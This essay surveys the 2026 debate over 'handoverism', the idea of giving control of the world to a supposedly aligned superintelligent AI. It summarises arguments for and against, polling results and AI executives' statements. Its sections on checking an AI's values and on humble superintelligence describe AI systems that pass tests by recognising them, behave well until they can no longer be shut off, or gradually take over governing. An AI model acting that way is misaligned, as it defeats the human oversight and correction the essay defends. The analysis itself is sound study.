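The town council can limit its planner because it still has the power to reject a budget, stop a trial or buy a different planner. In the autumn of 2026, a public argument began over whether humanity should ever give up this kind of power and let an AI system much wiser than people decide for everyone.

Much of the argument concerns *Against Against Handover*, an essay the blogger Scott Alexander published in October. As Parekh (2026) explains in *AI: ‘Handoverism’*, Alexander separates two views that critics often conflate. Successionists think AI should replace humans as rulers of the Earth, even at the expense of human interests. Handoverists, whose view Alexander finds plausible, put human interests first but think the best way to serve them may be to hand control to aligned AI systems, meaning systems that share those interests.

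### The case for handing over

Alexander compares government to a service. People let machines take over other services once the machines perform them better, and running a country might be one more. The essay describes five versions of the idea, including "President Claude" and "Night Watchman". In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) thinks Alexander prefers the fifth, called "God". In that version, people build a godlike AI, satisfy themselves that it is fully aligned, and ask it to "please arrange the world as you see fit".

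Supporters of letting a wiser AI decide often point to self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive much less once statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers. Similarly, if an AI could run a health service that saved 10,000 more lives a year than the present one, each year of insisting on human management would mean 10,000 avoidable deaths, which supporters can fairly ask opponents to justify.

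Human rulers also have a long record of overconfidence. During China's Great Leap Forward, which began in 1958, local officials exaggerated their harvests to please their superiors, the state took grain based on those reports, and tens of millions of people starved. A ruler who understood how unreliable the figures were would have done far better. But the famine lasted so long partly because officials who told the truth risked punishment, so it supports having rulers whom people can correct as much as it supports having wiser ones.

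Perhaps the best argument for handing decisions to an AI is that a fully aligned one would care about self-government if people do. The town planner ignored the friendships at the market because they weren't in its objective. An AI with people's real values wouldn't make that mistake, and if people hated being ruled by a machine, it might return most decisions to them.

Some people expect a handover but do not want one. An employee of a leading AI company told Teslo that it was not their preferred outcome, but that they saw no other option once superintelligence arrived, and that it was better than everyone dying. Teslo guesses, from a few weeks of conversations in San Francisco, that 30% to 40% of the AI safety community outside the companies supports some version of the idea. That figure seems to include people who are only resigned to a handover.

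### Whose welfare the AI would serve

In *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks warns that utilitarians at AI companies imagine a universe full of blissful AI systems and might risk human extinction to create it.

Some invented numbers show how utilitarian reasoning could favour building superintelligence despite a high risk of extinction. Suppose a future without superintelligence is worth 1 unit, a cosmos full of happy AI systems is worth 1,000, and extinction with nothing afterwards is worth 0. Building superintelligence with a 10% risk of extinction is then worth 0.9 × 1,000 = 900 units. Even at a 99% risk it is worth 10, ten times as much as not building it. If there is only a 1% chance that AI systems can feel anything, the gamble with a 10% risk is still worth about 9. This is the problem of fanaticism again, in which a very large guessed value determines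 the decision.

A utilitarian could reply that the same arithmetic supports waiting. If ten years of research would cut the risk from 10% to 5%, waiting would gain 50 units, and delaying a future of millions of years by ten years would lose almost nothing. This is a good reply for someone who can safely wait. But AI companies have rivals, and a company that expects a less careful rival to build the system first may decide to hurry.

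Handoverism, as Alexander defines it, avoids this calculation because it puts human interests first. People would still have to make sure that the AI put them first too.

### Checking an AI's values first

Alexander's "God" version applies only to an AI that people have determined to be fully aligned. Teslo asks how anyone could ever determine that.

The comparison with cars fails here because nobody can observe how an AI would rule the world before it does so. A regulator can count crashes per million miles during testing because the cars will drive on the same roads afterwards. People can only observe an AI's behaviour beforehand, while they can still switch it off, and an AI with bad values would have a good reason to behave well until they no longer could.

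Suppose the designers are 90% sure that their AI has good values. An AI with good values always passes their tests, and one with bad values passes 95% of the time because it recognises when it is being tested. After a pass, the designers' confidence should rise to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.95), or about 90.5%. If an AI that can fool one test can fool them all, further passes should not raise it any more. A test that only 5% of AIs with bad values could pass would instead raise it to 99.4%. Such a test would probably have to examine the AI's internal workings as well as its behaviour, and current methods of examining those workings are imperfect.

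Even an AI that deceives no one might pursue an objective that is slightly wrong, which can be enough for disaster, as in the railway example from Cross and colleagues. A handoverist can correctly answer that "fully aligned" excludes this case, but then the argument applies only to an AI that people may never be able to identify.

### Taking the power back

People could hand power to an AI with much less certainty that it was good if they could take the power back. Suppose human rule is worth 50 units, rule by a good AI 100 and rule by a bad one 0. A permanent handover is then worthwhile only if the AI is more than 50% likely to be good. If people could instead notice a bad AI and return to human rule after losing 5 units, the handover would be worthwhile if the AI were more than about 9% likely to be good.

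Overconfident people would see little need to keep the handover reversible. If they are 90% sure the AI is good, a permanent handover is worth 90 units to them and a reversible one 94.5, so they might give up the option to reverse it for a small gain in efficiency. If the real chance that the AI is good is 30%, the permanent handover is worth only 30, much less than human rule, while the reversible one is worth 61.5.

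People could also lose the ability to take back control from an AI without anyone abolishing their right to do so. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, quoted by Castro (2026) in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, fears that within five to twenty years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science. A parliament could then still have the legal right to dismiss the AI, but nobody would be left who could run the power grid without it. Teslo makes a related point about gradual disempowerment, some researchers' term for people losing the influence they now have through their work and their place in institutions. This could happen even if the AI had good values.

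Governments could preserve their ability to stop relying on the AI by running essential services without it for a few weeks every year, much as hospitals practise for power cuts. They would lose some of the AI's benefits during those weeks, and a government competing with neighbouring countries would be tempted to skip the exercise.

### Self-rule for its own sake

Some critics would object to handing decisions to an AI even if it were good and people could dismiss it. Teslo finds it hard to see what democracy would mean in such a world, or where most of humanity would get a chance to consent. Zhou (2026) objects more bluntly, writing "I do not consent" in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*.

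Zhou, who writes the blog *Tracing Woodgrains*, also denies that there is any single human will for an AI to follow. Yudkowsky once proposed that an AI should act on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. Zhou answers that nobody has such a volition, because every person, group and AI is a coalition of competing wills. Zhou considers this competition often productive, and argues that a permanent peace would leave some of these wills as permanent losers, who would be right to reject it.

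Human governments also impose one policy on people who want different things, but a party that loses the town's election can win the next one. This argument therefore counts against an AI ruler mainly because the AI's rule might be permanent. Zhou also claims that nobody should be trusted with absolute power, whatever their aims, and that a future is worth building only if it lets people improve themselves instead of solving all their problems for them. Neither of these claims depends on the AI's rule being permanent.

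A handoverist who cares only about results would treat self-improvement as one good among others and ask the AI to provide plenty of it. For Zhou, that would miss the point, because whoever held the power would be giving people their independence as a gift. This is the same disagreement as the one about Walter and the visitors, in which one side treats consent as authority and the other treats it as evidence.

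People can value self-rule without making every decision themselves. Voters already leave interest rates to central banks and verdicts to courts, partly because they expect better decisions. They still govern themselves, because their representatives can change the central bank's instructions or the law. People could delegate a great deal of work to an AI on the same terms.

### What Americans told a pollster

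The polling firm Blue Rose Research asked slightly more than 2,000 people, chosen to represent American adults, about the futures that AI companies describe as success. Teslo (2026), in *Building an unpopular world*, summarises the answers:

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Oppose legal rights for AI | 72% |
| Want humans to make all major decisions | 68% |
| See an AI-run future negatively | 67% |
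| Oppose a world without work | 65% |
| Reject living in a world run by superintelligent AI | 59% |
| Would push a button to stop AI from advancing | 58% |
| Want no superintelligent AI agents to exist | 45% |

With a sample this large, chance alone would usually move a figure by only about 2 points. The wording seems to matter more, since the answers about an "AI-run future" and "a world run by superintelligent AI" differ by 8 points, though the phrases sound much alike. "All major decisions" is also vague, because someone could want humans to make all of them and still be happy for an AI to drive the car or choose a drug dose.

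Teslo reads the results as a rejection of AI even when it goes right, since the poll described hopeful futures rather than disasters. That may be too strong, because respondents can reject a hopeful future either because they dislike it or because they doubt it would stay hopeful. Some people refused the experience machine out of a similar doubt, fearing it might malfunction. A pollster could separate these reasons by asking people who reject AI rule whether they would still reject it if they were certain the AI was benevolent and they could dismiss it. If most changed their minds, the public's objection would be closer to the problem of checking an AI's values than to Zhou's objection.

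The poll is good evidence against the claim that most Americans already want a handover. Even if the figures had been reversed, it could not have provided consent, because respondents were giving an opinion about an imaginary future and nobody asked them to authorise anything. Two thousand people also can't consent on behalf of everyone else, and the United States has only about 4% of the world's population.

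A handover might still benefit people despite these figures, because majorities can be wrong about what will improve their lives. But a company that builds such a system without majority support would need some other source of authority, and its confidence that people will be grateful is a poor one.

### What the companies have said

In late November, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some employees at Anthropic, the maker of Claude, believe humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills cited unnamed people familiar with internal discussions. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

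Mills also collected remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February Amodei said that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. The same month he said that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first. In a 2024 essay he imagined an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to their own view of what to reward in humans, possibly derived from human values. But he has said that in many cases people will want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

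Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and wrote that no gain in efficiency or security was worth the loss of "legitimacy or self-determination". He compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, which would not be justified even if it made decisions more efficiently. Taken at face value, this rejects judging government as a service, by its results. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, adds that Amodei opposes handing governance to AI but has mixed views on automating particular tasks. He thinks letting AI drive cars or design cancer drugs would often save lives, but that some other uses may need to be slowed or stopped.

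Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that readers can reasonably infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing, and that other Anthropic leaders have been much more explicit. The Straits Times, in *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026), notes that Amodei's reply did not address his earlier remarks on the subject. Mowshowitz (2026), however, in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds the reply consistent with Amodei's other public statements. The closest to an exception was a 2023 company slide describing a "utopia ruled by god in a box", which Mowshowitz doubts received full corporate approval.

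Most of the remarks Mills collected are about particular tasks, so they fit Amodei's distinction. The passage about distributing resources is harder to fit, because deciding who gets what is a large part of governing. But Amodei offered it as one possible future. The public record therefore supports the claim that he would let AI make some very important decisions, but only weakly supports the claim that he wants it to rule.

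The distinction may not last. Suppose the town council lets its planner set the bus timetable, then rank the housing repairs, then draft the budget. Councillors approve the budget every year without changes because the planner's drafts are always better than theirs. Each step automates a task, and nobody votes for a handover, but after ten years the planner is in practice governing the town.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a gradual handover of society's future to AI a "terrible idea", according to Castro, and Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, has also spoken against one. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* that Amodei complained that rival executives repeat slogans about human control without changing their products, and that Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed with him. All of these executives have a commercial interest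 in what they say, because their companies sell systems that do more and more work without supervision, and Anthropic had gone public only the week before.

It would be more informative to know which decisions each company's systems already make alone, and how often a person reverses one. Mowshowitz describes a proposal of this kind from Apollo Research, an AI safety evaluator. Apollo wants governments to get reports on how much of the relevant work AI companies have automated.

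### Plans that might not hold

Mowshowitz opposes a handover but thinks every alternative he has heard is either worse or too unstable to last. He describes the approach of most AI companies as "The Plan is No Plan". In his view, they know that a handover is unpopular and a poor solution, but they have nothing better to offer. They talk vaguely about democracy and hope that someone, perhaps a wiser AI, will work out the details.

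Mowshowitz's example of a serious alternative comes from the computer scientist Boaz Barak, who wants people to stay in control by monitoring AI systems. Well-behaved systems would also stay ahead of badly behaved ones and use that lead to keep the badly behaved ones too weak to endanger the world. Barak accepts that this won't work on the current path. It would need a limit on how fast AI improves, and Mowshowitz points out that Barak doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one.

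The only plan Mowshowitz considers less doomed is not to build superintelligent AI. This plan is also unstable, because every capable developer would have to hold back indefinitely. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" observed that it is easy to oppose a handover in principle, but that for decades the organisations that bet on machines have been the ones that succeeded. Blue Rose's respondents might stop AI if they could do it by pushing a button, but nobody can. Some people in the industry told Teslo that they wanted an outside force to stop them because they couldn't stop on their own, which suggests that a binding rule would meet less resistance than the competition between companies implies.

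### A humble superintelligence

In *Humble Superintelligence*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2026) proposes that designers make a very capable AI humble, cautious and multilateral, so that they can build it without putting it in charge.

Like anyone, a humble AI would think it was right when it disagreed with people, but it would recognise a significant chance that it was wrong. Schwitzgebel compares it to a professor who could easily out-argue a student about Kant and still accept that the student's reading might be correct. The professor can stay humble by imagining an equally expert philosopher who takes the student's side, and a superintelligent AI could likewise imagine another superintelligence that disagrees with it.

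A cautious AI would often refrain from doing what it thought best. It would take a small step, wait to see how people reacted, and reassess. If someone asked it to arrange the world as it saw fit, it would presumably begin by changing very little. Before acting, a multilateral AI would seek the support of others, including people and AI systems with different designs and goals. It would give them information and arguments on both sides without manipulating them.

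Schwitzgebel's main reason is that ordinary decision theory makes everyone "a decider for the world". An agent that can bring about an outcome alone may do so even if 99% of people think the outcome is worse. The risk grows with the number of agents. If 20 AI systems consider a harmful plan, each with an independent 5% chance of mistaking it for a good one, and any of them can act alone, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If a majority must agree, the chance that the plan goes ahead is less than one in a billion. But if all 20 come from the same base model and share the same mistake, the chance is 5% under either rule, which is why the differences in design matter.

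Schwitzgebel borrows from Edmund Burke, who argued after the French Revolution that sudden change has wide and unforeseeable consequences. Greater intelligence might not remove this problem. A superintelligent AI might have to carry out all of another's reasoning to predict what it will do, and neither could do that in time if both were already using their full capacity.

The proposal describes what designers should aim for, and Schwitzgebel says only that they could "probably" achieve it. Designers would have the same difficulty checking for humility as for good values, because an AI that wanted power could keep asking for approval until it no longer needed it. Humility still has a practical advantage, since an AI that takes small steps and waits for a response gives people many chances to discover that it isn't humble. With the "God" version, they have only one chance, before the AI takes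 over.

Schwitzgebel also suggests that an AI might take a Daoist attitude and value human life as a nature lover values wild animals, without interfering for its own benefit or for ours. Jared Harris, a reader, objected that this could turn into preserving humans as a kind of natural beauty, regardless of what they wanted, or into managing them so discreetly that they thought they had done everything themselves. Schwitzgebel was inclined to agree. Even an AI that left people alone could set the limits they lived within without consulting them.
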